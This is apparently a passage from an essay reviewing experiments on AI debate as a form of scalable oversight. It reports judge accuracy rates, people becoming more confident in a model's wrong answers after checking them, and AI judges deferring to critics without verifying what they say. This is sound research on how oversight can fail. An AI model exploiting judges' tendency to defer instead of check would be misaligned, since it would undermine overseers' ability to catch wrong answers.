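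In her comments on prover-estimator debate, Barnes argued that experiments should test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably, not only whether they beat a comparison group. Both 70 and 58 percent are poor by that standard.

Neither study measured how well people judge isolated leaves. The judges read both sides in full, so they could notice a dropped point or a change of meaning that someone who saw only one leaf would miss. But they also had to weigh a whole dispute, which may be harder than checking one fact. The debaters weren't trained to defeat these judges, and 100-word turns leave little room for an argument with a thousand steps. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because answering them took many steps of reasoning.

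Simpler forms of help have done less well. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with the help of a language model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people using it and 73 percent for people who also saw one argument for each answer. In a larger experiment, people could check the model's answers online over several weeks. After checking, they became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

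Experiments with AI judges suggest that criticism is more useful when the judge checks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge checked far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's word as evidence. A person who receives a single leaf from a debate could make the same mistake, especially if checking it means opening a wall.
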